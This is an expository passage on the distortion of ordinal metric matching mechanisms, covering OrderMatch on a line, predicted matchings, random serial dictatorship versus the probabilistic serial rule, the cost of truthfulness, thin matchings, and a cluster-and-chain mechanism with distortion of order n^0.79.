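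Step 2 depends on using the right agents' lists. Suppose the agents are at −1, 0 and 2 and the items at −2, 0 and 2, so the optimal total distance is 1. The agent at 0 is equally far from the items at −2 and 2 and ranks the one at 2 higher. A mechanism that used only the lists of this agent and the agent at 2 would treat the item at −2 as an outlier. It might then send the agent at −1 to the item at 2 and the agent at 2 to the item at −2, for a total of 7. The item at −2 can be sorted, because the agent at −1 ranks it above the item at 2. The original version of OrderMatch uses the lists of one agent with favourite L and one with favourite R, and avoids this error by choosing the pair that leaves the fewest outliers.

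### Why the distortion is at most 3

Let O be the left-to-right matching, and suppose that the mechanism gives agent i the item O(j), which the best matching gives to agent j. The proof looks for a *meeting item* X that is no farther from i than O(i) is, and no farther from j than O(j) is. If X exists, i can reach O(j) by way of X and j:

d(i,O(j)) ≤ d(i,X) + d(j,X) + d(j,O(j)) ≤ d(i,O(i)) + 2·d(j,O(j)).

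There is a meeting item in each of the following cases:

- If i and j have the same favourite, X is that favourite.
- If O(i) and O(j) are both outliers, X is L, because every agent ranks L above every outlier.
- If exactly one of O(i) and O(j) is an outlier, suppose that it lies on the left. All the sortable items are then to its right. The agent who should get the outlier is at least as near to R, and therefore also at least as near to everything between the outlier and R. If the other agent's optimal item lies in this stretch, X is that item. If it lies to the right of R, X is R, because nobody is nearer to an item beyond R than to R itself.

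In every metric, if all agents have the same favourite, the first case covers every pair and any matching has a cost of at most 3 times the optimum.

The remaining errors involve agents with different favourites whose optimal items are both sortable. In the example with the outlier at −6, the agent at 1 takes the item at 2, so the agent at 2 gets the item at 4, which should go to the agent at 4. If these two agents exchange items, the agent at 1 has the item at 4 and the agent at 2 has the item at 2. Their assignments then cross, so the cost cannot fall. A second exchange gives the agent at 1 the item at 8 and the agent at 4 the item at 4.

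Only the agents at 1 and 8 now have the wrong items, with distances of 7 and 14, and the total is still 21. For this pair the item at 8 is a meeting item, so the bound applies.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that such exchanges can always remove every error of this kind. The mechanism matches along the correct order, so an agent can get an item meant for a group further right only if an agent from the left has taken an item meant for the first agent's group, and that second agent is available for the exchange. The final matching costs at least as much as the original for every k, and all its errors have meeting items.

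The last step of the proof adds up the inequalities for the k agents who travel farthest in this final matching. Each agent appears at most once as i and at most once as j, so the sum is at most the optimal k-centrum cost plus twice that cost. Because the mechanism does not use k, the same matching is within a factor of 3 of optimal for every k, from the longest journey (k = 1) to the total distance (k equal to the number of agents). Hastings and Richter point out that the factor of 3 also holds for every monotone symmetric norm.

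### No ordinal mechanism does better

The lower bounds of 3 for deterministic mechanisms and 3 − 2/n for randomised ones come from examples on a line. The example for the total distance also works for every k-centrum cost with k at least 2.

A different example bounds how much randomising can help when the objective is to minimise the longest journey. It has n − 1 agents at 0, n − 1 items at 1, one agent at 2 and one item at 3, and all the agents' lists are identical. The best matching sends the agent at 2 to the item at 3, and everyone travels 1. If an agent at 0 gets that item instead, the longest journey is 3. Since the mechanism cannot distinguish between the agents, the agent at 2 may get the item at 3 with probability only 1/n. Randomising can therefore lower the distortion by at most 2/n.

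Minimizing the total distance is thus easier on a line than in a general metric, where the logarithmic lower bound applies. To get below 3 on a line, a mechanism needs more than rankings, such as the approval sets and facility distances that Gkatzelis and colleagues add.

### When both sides submit rankings

Suppose pupils and tutors live along one road, each pupil needs one tutor, and each side ranks the other by distance. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues show that these rankings determine an optimal matching, so the distortion is 1 for every k-centrum cost.

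In the example with two agents and two items, the agents are at 0 and 1, the items are at 0 and 2, and both agents submit the same list. If the items also had lists, the item at 2 would rank the agent at 1 first, and the mechanism could match them.

In general, the tutors' lists reveal the order of the pupils, in one of two ways:

- **All pupils rank the same tutor last.** All the pupils then live on the same side of this tutor. If the tutor had pupils on both sides, no other tutor could live farther left or farther right, and there would be only one tutor. The tutor's own list therefore gives the pupils in order.
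- **The pupils' last choices include two tutors.** These must be the leftmost and the rightmost tutor. Every pupil to the left of the leftmost tutor has that tutor as a favourite, so all the other pupils live to the right, and the leftmost tutor's list sorts them. The rightmost tutor's list sorts the pupils whose favourite is the leftmost tutor.

The same method gives the order of the tutors. Each order may still run in either direction, and one more comparison aligns them. For example, if the pupils' last choices include two tutors, the pupil at one end of the road ranks the tutor at the other end last. The mechanism can then match pupils to tutors in order from left to right.

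A mechanism that has the pupils' lists does not need most of the tutors' lists. If it can ask a tutor questions such as "Who is your third choice?", 3n − 4 answers are enough for n pupils and n tutors, compared with n(n − 1) for the tutors' full lists. With 100 pupils and 100 tutors, that is 296 answers instead of 9,900. The mechanism asks at most two tutors for their complete lists, which it uses to sort the pupils, and asks each remaining tutor only for a favourite pupil. It uses the favourites to find which tutors live near the pupil at one end of the road, and then sorts all the tutors using the lists of two pupils. If it starts without any lists, 5n − 4 answers are enough, or 496 in this example.

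Nearly every tutor must answer at least one question, however. Suppose the pupils live close together and the tutors live far from them and from each other. Any tutor could then be on either side of the pupils without changing any pupil's list. If two tutors have answered no questions, either of them may be the only tutor on one side, and that tutor should get the pupil who lives at that end. A mechanism that asks only for complete lists therefore needs them from at least n − 1 tutors.

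### A predicted matching

A school office usually has some prediction of a good assignment, perhaps from last year's or from a statistical model. A *learning-augmented* mechanism uses such a prediction. Its *consistency* is its distortion when the prediction is correct, and its *robustness* is its distortion when the prediction may be arbitrarily wrong. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues asked whether a matching mechanism on a line could have consistency below 3 and still have robustness 3. The two goals conflict in voting even on a line, where Berger, Feldman and colleagues proved in 2024 that a deterministic rule with consistency 2 cannot have robustness below 5.

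Hastings and Richter show that matching requires no trade-off between consistency and robustness. Their mechanism receives a predicted matching and achieves consistency 1 and robustness 3 for every k-centrum cost. Neither number can be lower. The robustness bound holds because a mechanism whose prediction is fixed in advance is an ordinary ordinal mechanism, which has distortion at least 3.

The result relies on two choices that OrderMatch leaves open. Hastings and Richter prove that the distortion is still at most 3 if a mechanism gives the outliers to any agents before matching the others in order. The mechanism may also break ties between agents with the same favourite in any way. Both choices follow the prediction, so each outlier goes to the agent who has it in the predicted matching, and agents with the same favourite are ordered by their predicted items.

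The mechanism's matching never has a higher cost than the predicted one. A series of swaps turns the predicted matching into the mechanism's. The agents who have no outlier are listed in the order of their predicted items, and whenever two neighbours in the list have different favourites and are in the wrong order, they swap items. Each swap uncrosses two assignments, so the cost cannot rise. If the predicted matching's cost is 20% above the optimum, the cost of the mechanism's matching is at most 20% above it.

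In the example with the outlier at −6, a correct prediction gives the optimal total distance of 7. If the prediction instead matches the agents at 1, 2, 4 and 8 to the items at 8, 4, 2 and −6, the total is 25. The mechanism keeps the agent at 8 matched to the outlier and matches the other agents and items in order from left to right, which lowers the total to 21.

Other kinds of prediction are less useful. Even knowing the exact positions of all the agents does not allow a consistency below 3. Suppose the agents are at 0 and 1 and both rank item P above item Q. These rankings fit P at 0 and Q at 2, but also P at 1 and Q at −1. The optimal total distance is 1 in both cases, but giving Q to the agent at 0 makes the total 3 in the first case, and giving Q to the agent at 1 makes it 3 in the second. Knowing the exact positions of the items does not help either, since the best possible distortion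 for a deterministic mechanism is still 3.

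## Random order, simultaneous eating and the cost of truthfulness, 2026

In general metrics, where no constant distortion is possible, the best known upper bound for many years was n, achieved by random serial dictatorship (RSD). The worst known examples for RSD had a distortion of only order n^0.29, so RSD might have been much better than this bound. In a 2026 doctoral thesis, Prasanna Ramakrishnan conjectured that its distortion is at most of order n^(1−ε) for some constant ε > 0. In November 2026, Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues disproved this by constructing examples in which the distortion of RSD is at least of order n/√(log n), so the upper bound of n is nearly tight.

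### A cascade with many routes

On the line with growing groups, the cascade has only one route, so each group must be several times larger than all the previous ones combined. The new construction gives the cascade many routes.

Its locations form a grid of levels, from 0 to D, and columns. Level 0 has a single location with q agents and no items, and their q items are at a separate point at distance 1. Every other location has as many items as agents. A path of length 2^(h−1) connects each location at level h to its *parents*, the locations at level h − 1 in earlier columns. In the best matching, the q agents at level 0 travel 1 each and everyone else stays in place, so OPT is q. An agent at level D who finds no item at their own location must travel at least 2^(D−1).

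Agents rank the items at their own location first, then those at the earlier locations from which theirs descends. They then rank the items one level further on, starting with the earliest column, and after those the q separate items.

To analyse the random order, suppose that each agent arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. Each column has a deadline by which its items should be gone. Say two neighbouring columns have deadlines 0.5 and 0.6, and a location in the second column has 250 agents and 250 items. By time 0.6, about 150 of its own agents have arrived and taken items, leaving 100. Its parents have 1,000 agents in total, and about 100 of them arrive between 0.5 and 0.6. Everything these agents prefer is already gone, so they take the remaining 100 items. The location's last 100 agents must then look elsewhere, and the shortage moves to the next level.

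Parent agents who arrive after 0.6 do the same to a location in the next column. The same 1,000 agents can therefore exhaust many groups one after another, and the groups can be much smaller than on the line. Each further level doubles the distance but multiplies the number of agents by only √e, about 1.65. For the shortage to reach the last level, q must also grow by a factor of about 1.21 per level. The ratio of the last journey to OPT then grows by a factor of 2/1.21 per level, also about 1.65, so it grows in proportion to n except for a factor of order √(log n).

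Some items can be left over at a deadline by chance, so Charikar and colleagues study a modified process that deletes them. If the modified process deletes k items, the real process has at most k more items than the modified one at any later time. The expected number of deletions is at most 1, because the construction has slightly more parent agents than it needs and omits locations that are too small for random variation to average out. After the last deadline, at least two agents of the last level are still to come on average, so on average at least one of them finds no item at home.

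The result concerns the rate of growth. With the constants in the proof, the number of agents has more than ten billion digits, so the line with growing groups is still the more informative example for a town.

The same bounds apply to the greedy algorithm for online matching when requests arrive in random order, where Gairing and Klimm had left the same gap. Sharath Raghvendra's 2016 algorithm achieves order log n in random order, and no online algorithm can do better, according to *Online Metric Matching with Unknown i.i.d. Arrivals* (2026). *Optimal analysis of Greedy for stochastic online Euclidean matching* (2026) reports that Raghvendra's algorithm also has a nearly optimal guarantee when an adversary chooses the order. Most of greedy's loss therefore comes from always taking the nearest server rather than from not knowing later arrivals.

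### Eating at equal speed

The main alternative to RSD in economics is the *probabilistic serial rule*, which Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin introduced in 2001. It treats every item as one unit of food. From time 0 to time 1, all agents eat at a speed of one unit per unit of time, each eating their favourite item among those not yet finished. At the end, all the food is gone and every agent has eaten one unit in total. An agent who has eaten a third of an item receives it with probability 1/3. By a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann, there is a lottery over complete matchings with exactly these probabilities.

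The probabilistic serial rule can be better for everyone than RSD. Suppose agents 1 and 2 rank four items A, B, C, D, and agents 3 and 4 rank them B, A, D, C. Under RSD, agent 1 receives A, B, C and D with probabilities 5/12, 1/12, 5/12 and 1/12. Under the probabilistic serial rule, agent 1 receives A or C with probability 1/2 each, so it trades a 1/12 chance of B for A and a 1/12 chance of D for C. The other three agents gain in the same way. The rule is also *envy-free*, meaning that no agent would rather have another agent's probabilities, because everyone always eats the best item available to them. *Random Serial Dictatorship versus Probabilistic Serial Rule* (2015) sets out these differences. Bogomolnaia and Eun Jeong Heo showed that no other rule combines this kind of efficiency and envy-freeness with a further condition on how lists may affect the outcome, as *Tight Efficiency Bounds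 for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms* (2025) reports.

The trade-off is that the rule is not truthful. Suppose agents 1 and 2 rank three items A, B, C and agent 3 ranks them B, C, A. With honest lists, agent 1 gets A with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/3. If agent 1 claims to like B best, both probabilities fall to 1/4. Agent 1 therefore gains by lying if it lives almost as near to B as to A, and far from C.

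In the four-agent line example, agents at 1, 2, 4 and 8 simultaneously eat items at −ε, 2, 4 and 8.

| Time | Agent at 1 | Agent at 2 | Agent at 4 | Agent at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | item at 2 | item at 2 | item at 4 | item at 8 |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | item at −ε | item at 4 | item at 4 | item at 8 |
| 3/4 to 7/8 | item at −ε | item at −ε | item at 8 | item at 8 |
| 7/8 to 1 | item at −ε | item at −ε | item at −ε | item at −ε |

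The agent at 8 travels a distance of 8 with probability 1/8, or 1 on average. The other agents also travel about 1 each on average, so the total is about 4, while the optimum is about 1. Each further agent on the line would eat half as much of the far item as the previous one but be twice as far from it, so with n agents the ratio is about n.

### Why the loss is exponential

A small change to the line makes the loss far worse. Charikar and colleagues replace each location with a layer of two locations, each with one agent and one item. The distances still double from layer to layer. When their own item is finished, agents eat the first item of the next layer, then its second item, then the far item.

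Suppose the first item of some layer has just run out and time δ remains. The second item of that layer and all items in later layers have so far been eaten only by their own agents, so an amount δ of each is left.

- Three agents now eat the second item: its own agent and the two from the previous layer. It lasts for a time δ/3.
- Meanwhile two agents eat the first item of the next layer, its own agent and the one whose item has just run out. They leave δ/3 of it. The agent from the second location then joins them, and the three finish it in a time δ/9.

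The time remaining is now δ − δ/3 − δ/9 = 5δ/9. On the simple line, each step halves the remaining time, which exactly cancels the doubling of the distance. Here the last agent's expected distance grows by a factor of 2·5/9 = 10/9 per layer. With n/2 layers, the distortion is at least of order (10/9)^(n/2). With 100 agents, the last agent's expected distance is more than 150 times the optimum, and with 1,000 agents the ratio has 23 digits. Charikar and colleagues prove that no example is worse by more than a constant factor.

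This is surprising because the two rules behave similarly in large markets. Che and Kojima (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Probabilistic Serial and Random Priority Mechanisms*, proved that the two rules' assignment probabilities converge as the number of copies of each type of item grows. If every agent and item in the layered example is replaced by many copies, the probabilistic serial rule's ratio stays the same and RSD's ratio approaches it. But RSD's distortion is at most n, where n counts all the copies, so RSD needs exponentially many copies before it does as badly as the probabilistic serial rule.

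### Stopping just before the end

Almost all of this cost arises at the very end. Let C be the cost of what the agents have eaten by time t. The best matching provides a way to finish the meal at a cost of at most OPT + C, by detours like those that complete a near-perfect matching. In this completion, every agent eats another 1 − t units, none of it nearer than the item they are eating now. The speed at which C is rising is therefore at most (OPT + C)/(1 − t). It follows that (1 − t)·(OPT + C) never increases. It starts at OPT, so

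C ≤ t/(1 − t)·OPT.

The cost is at most OPT at time 0.5 and at most 99·OPT at time 0.99. If the agents stop at time 1 − 1/(2n), the cost is at most (2n − 1)·OPT.

At that point the probabilities don't add up to 1. The mechanism completes them by choosing any full set of probabilities in which no entry is more than twice the share eaten so far. The total is at most (4n − 2)·OPT, so the distortion is of order n instead of exponential.

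Such a set always exists. The only obstacle would be a group of u agents who have eaten too much from the same v items, where v < u. By time t they have eaten t·u units in all, at most v of them from these items, so their doubled shares of other items add up to at least 2(t·u − v). They need u − v units from other items, and they have enough if v ≤ (2t − 1)·u. For t = 1 − 1/(2n), this condition is v ≤ (1 − 1/n)·u, which holds because v is at most u − 1 and u is at most n. Stopping earlier would not work, because when all the lists are identical, the agents start eating the last item at time 1 − 1/n and have eaten exactly half of it at time 1 − 1/(2n).

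On the four-agent line, the agents stop eating at time 7/8. The agent at 8 has eaten only the item at 8, so it is certain to receive that item, which leaves the item at 4 for the agent at 4. The agents at 1 and 2 have eaten 3/8 and 1/8 of the item at −ε, so they receive it with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. The expected total falls from 4 to 1.5.

This mechanism does as badly as RSD on the branching grid, with a ratio of at least order n/√(log n). A lower ratio requires a different way of handling the last few agents, which Charikar and colleagues also found.

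### What truthfulness costs

Serial dictatorship in a fixed order is truthful, but its distortion of 2^n − 1 is far above the 2n² of RepMatch. In 2023 Anari and colleagues asked whether other deterministic truthful mechanisms can do better. They examined *deferred acceptance*, a method common in school choice. Each school ranks pupils by priority. In each round, pupils without a place apply to their favourite school that has not yet rejected them, and each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants and rejects the rest. Pupils can't gain by lying, whatever the priorities are.

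Anari and colleagues proved that if the office fixes the priorities in advance, the distortion is at least 2^n − 1. In the bad example, the first item picks the agent with the highest priority on its list, the second item picks from the remaining agents, and so on. The i-th agent picked is at 2^(i−1), and the item that picked them is at 2^i, except the last item, which is just left of 0. The first agent applies to the item that picked them and keeps it. A later agent may first apply to earlier items, but loses them to the agents those items picked. At the item that picked the later agent, only earlier agents could have higher priority, and they never apply because they already hold an item they prefer. Each agent therefore ends up with the item that picked them, which produces the full cascade.

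The example depends on priorities unrelated to the distances. If each school gave priority to the nearest pupil, deferred acceptance would find the best matching on the four-agent line.

Charikar and colleagues extend the bound to every deterministic truthful mechanism that is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no reassignment could help one agent without hurting another. This condition seems harmless, because a reassignment that helps someone and hurts no one also lowers the total distance. Agents could even trade after RepMatch without increasing the total distance, so the exponential loss must come from truthfulness.

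Three agents are enough to show how the proof works. X, Y and Z are at 1, 2 and 4, and the items are at 0, 2 and 4. Ties go to the right, which gives these lists:

- X: 2, 0, 4
- Y: 2, 4, 0
- Z: 4, 2, 0

Averaging a mechanism over all ways of naming the agents gives agents with identical lists the same chance of receiving each item. Truthfulness implies that an agent who reorders their top k items keeps the same chance of receiving one of them. Otherwise, an agent whose true list gave the lower chance could gain by reporting the other list.

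If X submitted Y's list, the two would have equal chances of the item at 2. Z could not receive it, because Z would then swap with whoever had the item at 4, so X would get the item at 2 with probability 1/2. X's real list has the same first choice, so the probability is still 1/2. X never receives the item at 4, because X and Z would then swap, so X receives the one at 0 with probability 1/2.

Suppose instead that all three submit Z's list, so that each receives the item at 0 with probability 1/3. Switching X to Y's list only reorders the top two items, so X still gets the item at 0 with probability 1/3, and otherwise gets the item at 2. By the same reasoning as before, nothing changes when X returns to the real list. Y and Z still have identical lists, and each receives the item at 0 with probability 1/3. Returning Y to the real list again reorders only the top two items, so Y's probability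 of receiving the item at 0 stays 1/3.

Z therefore gets the item at 0 with probability 1 − 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, so under some naming of the agents the original mechanism must send Z from 4 to 0. The total distance is then 7 = 2³ − 1, while the optimum is 1. With n agents the probability is 1/n!, which is still positive, so a deterministic mechanism has distortion at least 2^n − 1. The longest journey in this example is 2^(n−1) times the best possible. This partly answers Hastings and Ramakrishnan's question of whether any deterministic truthful mechanism improves on serial dictatorship for that objective.

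Some randomised mechanisms, including RSD, avoid the exponential loss. A randomised mechanism is *truthful in expectation* if no agent can lower their expected distance by lying. Charikar and colleagues prove that every such mechanism has distortion at least 2^(c·√(log n)) for some constant c > 0, which grows faster than any power of log n but more slowly than any power of n. The only earlier lower bound was the one of order log n that holds for all mechanisms.

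The proof relies on one agent impersonating another. Suppose a mechanism found the best matching on the four-agent line and gave the agent at 1 the item at −ε. If that agent submitted the list of the agent at 2, the mechanism could not distinguish the two, and the agent at 1 would receive the item at 2, their true favourite, half the time. To make the lie succeed almost always, the proof uses groups of 1, r, r², …, r^k agents at 1, 2, 4, …, 2^k. Each position has one item per agent, except that the first group's item is at 0.

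Let D be the distortion of the mechanism, and let one agent from the group at 2^t submit the list of the next group. The submitted lists are then also consistent with a metric in which this agent is at 2^(t+1) and the optimum is 2^t + 1. Anyone in the enlarged group who misses out on an item there travels at least 2^t, so on average at most 2D of its members miss out. All members have the same chances, so the liar misses out with probability at most about 2D/r^(t+1). Since the agent prefers the next group's items to the item at 0, a truthful mechanism must give an honest agent the item at 0 with at most this probability.

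Adding this up over the r^t agents of a group gives at most 2D/r, and over all groups but the last, at most 2kD/r. An agent in the last group would travel 2^k to the item at 0, so the probability that one of them gets it is at most D/2^k. Somebody has to receive it, and therefore

1 ≤ D·(1/2^k + 2k/r).

With r = k·2^(k+1), D is at least 2^(k−1) and the number of agents is roughly r^k. For k = 8, this gives a distortion of at least 128 with about 8·10^28 agents, compared with 97 from the logarithmic bound. The logarithmic bound is stronger for smaller numbers of agents. The same proof covers envy-free mechanisms, because an agent who would gain by impersonating another envies that agent.

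The best distortion of a randomised truthful mechanism thus lies between 2^(c·√(log n)) and n, the upper bound from RSD. Charikar and colleagues conjecture that the distortion is at least n, up to logarithmic factors, for any such mechanism that returns only Pareto optimal matchings. In support, they cite Sophie Bade's theorem that randomly assigning the agents' roles always produces RSD if the original mechanism is deterministic, truthful and Pareto optimal, and agents can't change what others receive without changing what they receive themselves. They expect the conjecture to be hard to prove, because a proof would imply nearly the whole lower bound for RSD. They make no conjecture about truthful mechanisms in general, because some artificial ones are difficult to rule out.

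## Minimum-cost matching with sublinear distortion, 2026

At the start of 2026, the best guarantee for minimum-cost matching was a distortion of n, achieved by random serial dictatorship (RSD). The best deterministic mechanism, RepMatch, had a bound of order n². In July, *On Thin Perfect Matchings up to Polylogarithmic Factors*, by Alireza Haqi and Shayan Oveis Gharan, showed that deterministic mechanisms can do almost as well as randomised ones. In November, Charikar and colleagues found a mechanism with distortion of order n^0.79, the first *sublinear* bound (one that grows more slowly than n).

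### Replacing a lottery with one matching

The guarantee of a randomised mechanism covers only the average over its lottery. A deterministic mechanism has to commit to one matching, and the true metric may be the worst one for that matching. Anari and colleagues asked how much this commitment costs. Given the probabilities p(a,b) of a lottery, they look for a single matching M such that

cost(M,d) ≤ α·(sum of p(a,b)·d(a,b) over all pairs) for every metric d,

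with α as small as possible. If such a matching always exists, any randomised mechanism with distortion D yields a deterministic one with distortion αD.

Drawing one matching from the lottery is not good enough. Suppose 200 agents form 100 couples, and each agent has an item of their own. The lottery gives each agent their own item, except that it swaps each couple's items with probability 1/100, independently of the other couples. A single draw contains at least one swap with probability 63%. If one partner of a swapped couple is at one point with their own item, and all other agents and items are at another point at distance 1, the drawn matching costs 2, which is 100 times the lottery's average cost of 0.02.

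A safer method uses only pairs with probability at least 1/n². These pairs always contain a complete matching. Otherwise, by Hall's theorem, some group of agents would have fewer available items than members. The group's probabilities for all other items would then add up to at least 1 across at most n² pairs, so one of those pairs would have probability at least 1/n², a contradiction. The cost of each pair in the matching is at most n² times its contribution to the lottery's average cost, so α is at most n². Applied to RSD, this gives a deterministic mechanism with distortion n³, which is worse than RepMatch.

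### Thin matchings

The couple's swap had a high cost in a metric with only two points. In such a metric, the cost of a matching is the number of its pairs that are split between the two points. Anari and colleagues call a matching *β-thin* if, for every division of the agents and items into two sides, the number of its pairs split between the sides is at most β times the lottery's average.

Every division is a metric, so a matching that satisfies the inequality above must be α-thin. Thinness is also nearly sufficient because, by Bourgain's theorem, every metric is a weighted sum of divisions up to a factor of order log n. If M is β-thin, it costs at most β times as much as the lottery in each division, and therefore at most order β·log n times as much in any metric. This turns a question about unknown distances into one about counting pairs, which doesn't involve rankings either.

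Haqi and Oveis Gharan first show that a thin matching may have to use pairs that the lottery never produces. In their example, ten agents each have their own item, and there is one odd agent and one odd item. The lottery picks one of the ten pairs at random. The odd agent takes that pair's item, the agent who loses it takes the odd item, and everyone else keeps their own, so the odd agent never gets the odd item.

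Every matching in this lottery breaks up some pair. If that pair is at distance 1 from everyone else, the matching costs 2, while the lottery breaks up that pair with probability 1/10 and costs 0.2 on average. The ratio is 10, and it grows in proportion to the number of pairs. Haqi and Oveis Gharan prove that there is always a matching made only of the lottery's own pairs that is thin up to a factor of order n·log n, so this example is nearly the worst.

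The lottery never gives the odd item to the odd agent, but doing so is much better. Let A be the average, over the ten pairs, of the odd agent's distance to the pair's item plus the distance from the pair's agent to the odd item. Let B be the total distance within the ten pairs. The lottery costs A + 0.9·B on average. The direct matching costs at most A + 1.1·B, because the odd agent can reach the odd item through any of the ten pairs. This is at most 11/9 times the lottery's average cost in every metric.

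### A thin matching from a tree

To find such a matching in general, Haqi and Oveis Gharan arrange the agents and items on a tree with weighted edges. Removing edges from the tree divides the agents and items into two sides. A 2014 theorem of Harald Räcke and Chintan Shah provides a tree in which, for every division, the lightest set of edges that produces it weighs at least as much as the average number of pairs the lottery matches across that division, and at most order log n·log log n times as much.

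The algorithm then builds the matching from the leaves of the tree to the root. At each branching point, it matches as many of the agents and items that have arrived there as possible and passes the rest on.

In a branch with seven agents and five items, the rule matches five agents within the branch and passes on the other two. Every matching must send at least two agents out of the branch, so the lottery also has at least two pairs on average that leave it. Likewise, across each edge of the tree, the rule's matching has no more pairs than the lottery has on average.

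Any other division can be produced by removing tree edges, and we remove a set with the least total weight. Each pair of M across the division has a tree path that uses at least one removed edge. The number of such pairs is therefore at most the sum, over the removed edges, of the number of pairs whose paths use each edge. This sum is at most the total weight of the removed edges, which by Räcke and Shah's theorem is at most order log n·log log n times the lottery's average across the division.

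The matching is thus thin up to a factor of order log n·log log n, and Bourgain's theorem adds another factor of log n. A randomised mechanism with distortion D becomes a deterministic one with distortion of order

D·(log n)²·log log n.

For RSD, this gives a deterministic mechanism with distortion close to n instead of n². The conversion is mainly of theoretical interest. For 1,000 agents, the logarithms (to base 2) multiply to about 330, and the order notation omits a further constant. Anari and colleagues also know of no efficient way to compute RSD's probabilities exactly. Their conjecture that a constant factor of thinness is always possible is still open.

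The best deterministic mechanism for this problem has distortion within logarithmic factors of the best randomised one. A much larger gap had seemed possible because serial dictatorship has distortion n when the order of agents is random, but 2^n − 1 when it is fixed.

### Finishing what RSD leaves undone

Truncated RSD, which stops with k agents unmatched, has an expected cost of at most (n − k)/(k + 1) times the optimum. The last k agents are difficult to match to items without losing this advantage.

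To prepare for this, Charikar and colleagues use the rankings to group all agents and items into *balanced clusters*, each with as many items as agents. The *width* of a cluster is the largest distance between one of its agents and one of its items, and W is the sum of all the widths. If W is small, an agent's own cluster is a good place to look for a replacement item.

RSD now runs until k agents are left. Each of these agents then starts a chain:

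1. If the agent's cluster has an unused item, the agent takes it, and the chain ends.
2. Otherwise, the agent takes an item of the cluster that someone from another cluster holds. There must be one, because the cluster has as many items as agents and one of its own agents has nothing.
3. The agent who has lost that item continues the chain in their own cluster.

The four-agent cascade illustrates this, with agents at 1, 2, 4 and 8 and items at 2, 4, 8 and −ε. Suppose that the agents at 1 and 2 form a cluster with the items at 2 and −ε, and that each of the other two agents forms a cluster with the item at its own position. RSD happens to process the agents from left to right and stops with one agent left, so k is 1.

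| Agent at | Item from RSD | Item after the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | −ε |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | none | 8 |

The agent at 8 takes back the item at 8 from the agent at 4, who takes back the item at 4 from the agent at 2. The agent at 2 then takes the item at −ε, which is still free in that agent's cluster. The total distance is 3 + ε, compared with 15 + ε if the agent at 8 had taken the last free item.

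A badly chosen chain could keep returning to the same clusters, but there is always one that reaches an unused item and visits each cluster at most once. Consider all the clusters that chains from a given unmatched agent can reach, and suppose none of them has an unused item. Then agents hold every item in these clusters. Those agents must belong to these clusters too, because a chain that reaches an item's cluster can continue to the cluster of the agent holding it. But these clusters have as many agents as items, and at least one of their agents has no item, which is a contradiction. So some chain reaches an unused item, and the shortest such chain never returns to a cluster.

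A chain creates at most one new pair in each cluster, and that pair costs at most the cluster's width. One chain therefore adds at most W to the total cost, and the k chains together add at most k·W. RepMatch also forms clusters, but it uses them to give every agent an item, and its cost may include a cluster's width once for each member. With the chains, a cluster's width counts at most k times, however many members it has.

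Charikar and colleagues asked OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra for ways to finish a truncated RSD, and they credit it with developing this completion algorithm.

### Clusters with a small total radius

The clusters come from a randomised version of RepMatch. Clusters still merge when their representatives' claims overlap, but this version chooses the merged cluster's representative at random. RepMatch chooses by level, and a variant by Hastings and Ramakrishnan always keeps the representative of the larger cluster.

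To see why, let the *radius* of a cluster be the largest distance from its representative to any member or to any item the best matching gives to a member. The items the representative claims also lie within this distance of the representative, as in the analysis of RepMatch.

If two clusters of equal size, with radii x and y, claim the same item, their representatives are at most x + y apart. If the merged cluster keeps the first representative, each point in the second cluster is at most y + (x + y) = x + 2y from it, so the new radius is at most x + 2y. If it keeps the second, the new radius is at most 2x + y. When both radii are x, either choice gives a radius of at most 3x.

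The choice matters when the radii differ. If one is 0 and the other is x, keeping one representative gives a radius of up to 2x, and keeping the other gives x. The rankings may not show which is which, so a fixed rule may choose wrongly every time. The total radius could then double whenever the clusters double in size, and reach n·OPT. With a fair coin, the expected radius is at most

½·(x + 2y) + ½·(2x + y) = (3/2)·(x + y),

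so the total radius grows by a factor of only 3/2 on average. At the start, each agent's radius is the distance to their item in the best matching, and the total is OPT. Clusters can double in size at most log₂ n times, so in the end the expected total is at most

(3/2)^(log₂ n)·OPT = n^θ·OPT, where θ = log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.585.

Clusters of unequal size need a biased coin. If their sizes are p ≥ q, the smaller cluster's representative stays with probability (1 + q/p)^θ − 1, which is 1/2 when the sizes are equal. The proof divides each radius by the cluster's size to the power θ and shows that the sum of these scaled radii does not grow on average.

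For example, suppose a cluster of three agents with radius x merges with a single agent with radius y. The single agent becomes the representative with probability 18%, and the expected new radius is at most 1.18x + 1.82y. Dividing by 4^θ = 2.25 gives about 0.53x + 0.81y. Before the merger, the scaled radii added up to x/3^θ + y, or about 0.53x + y, so the expected sum has not grown.

The scaled radii initially add up to OPT, and when no claims overlap they still add up to at most OPT on average. Each cluster has at most n members, so the radii themselves add up to at most n^θ·OPT on average. Every member and item of a cluster is within the cluster's radius of its representative, so the cluster's width is at most twice its radius, and W is at most 2n^θ·OPT on average.

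In the four-agent cascade, the agents at 1 and 2 claim the same item and merge. With probability 1/2, the agent at 1 represents them, which produces the clusters in the example above, where W is about 2. Otherwise, the agent at 2 represents them and also claims the item at 4, and the agent at 4 joins the cluster. The agent at 2 then remains the representative with probability 73%, and W is about 4. If the agent at 4 replaces it, all four agents end up in one cluster, and W is about 8. On average, W is about 3.5, which is below the bound of 2·4^θ = 4.5.

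### Balancing the two costs

The expected total distance is at most

((n − k)/(k + 1) + 2k·n^θ)·OPT.

The first term is the cost of RSD until it stops, and the second is the cost of the chains. A larger k lowers the first and raises the second. They are of the same order when n/k equals k·n^θ, so that k is about n^((1−θ)/2) = n^0.21. Both are then of order

n^((1+θ)/2) = n^(log₄ 3) ≈ n^0.79.

The next table shows the best k in the formula for several numbers of agents. RSD's own bound equals the number of agents.

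| Agents | Agents left over (k) | Bound on RSD until it stops | Bound on the chains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 50 | 30 | 79 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 333 | 227 | 560 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1,999 | 1,750 | 3,749 |
| 1,000,000 | 11 | 83,300 | 71,200 | 154,500 |

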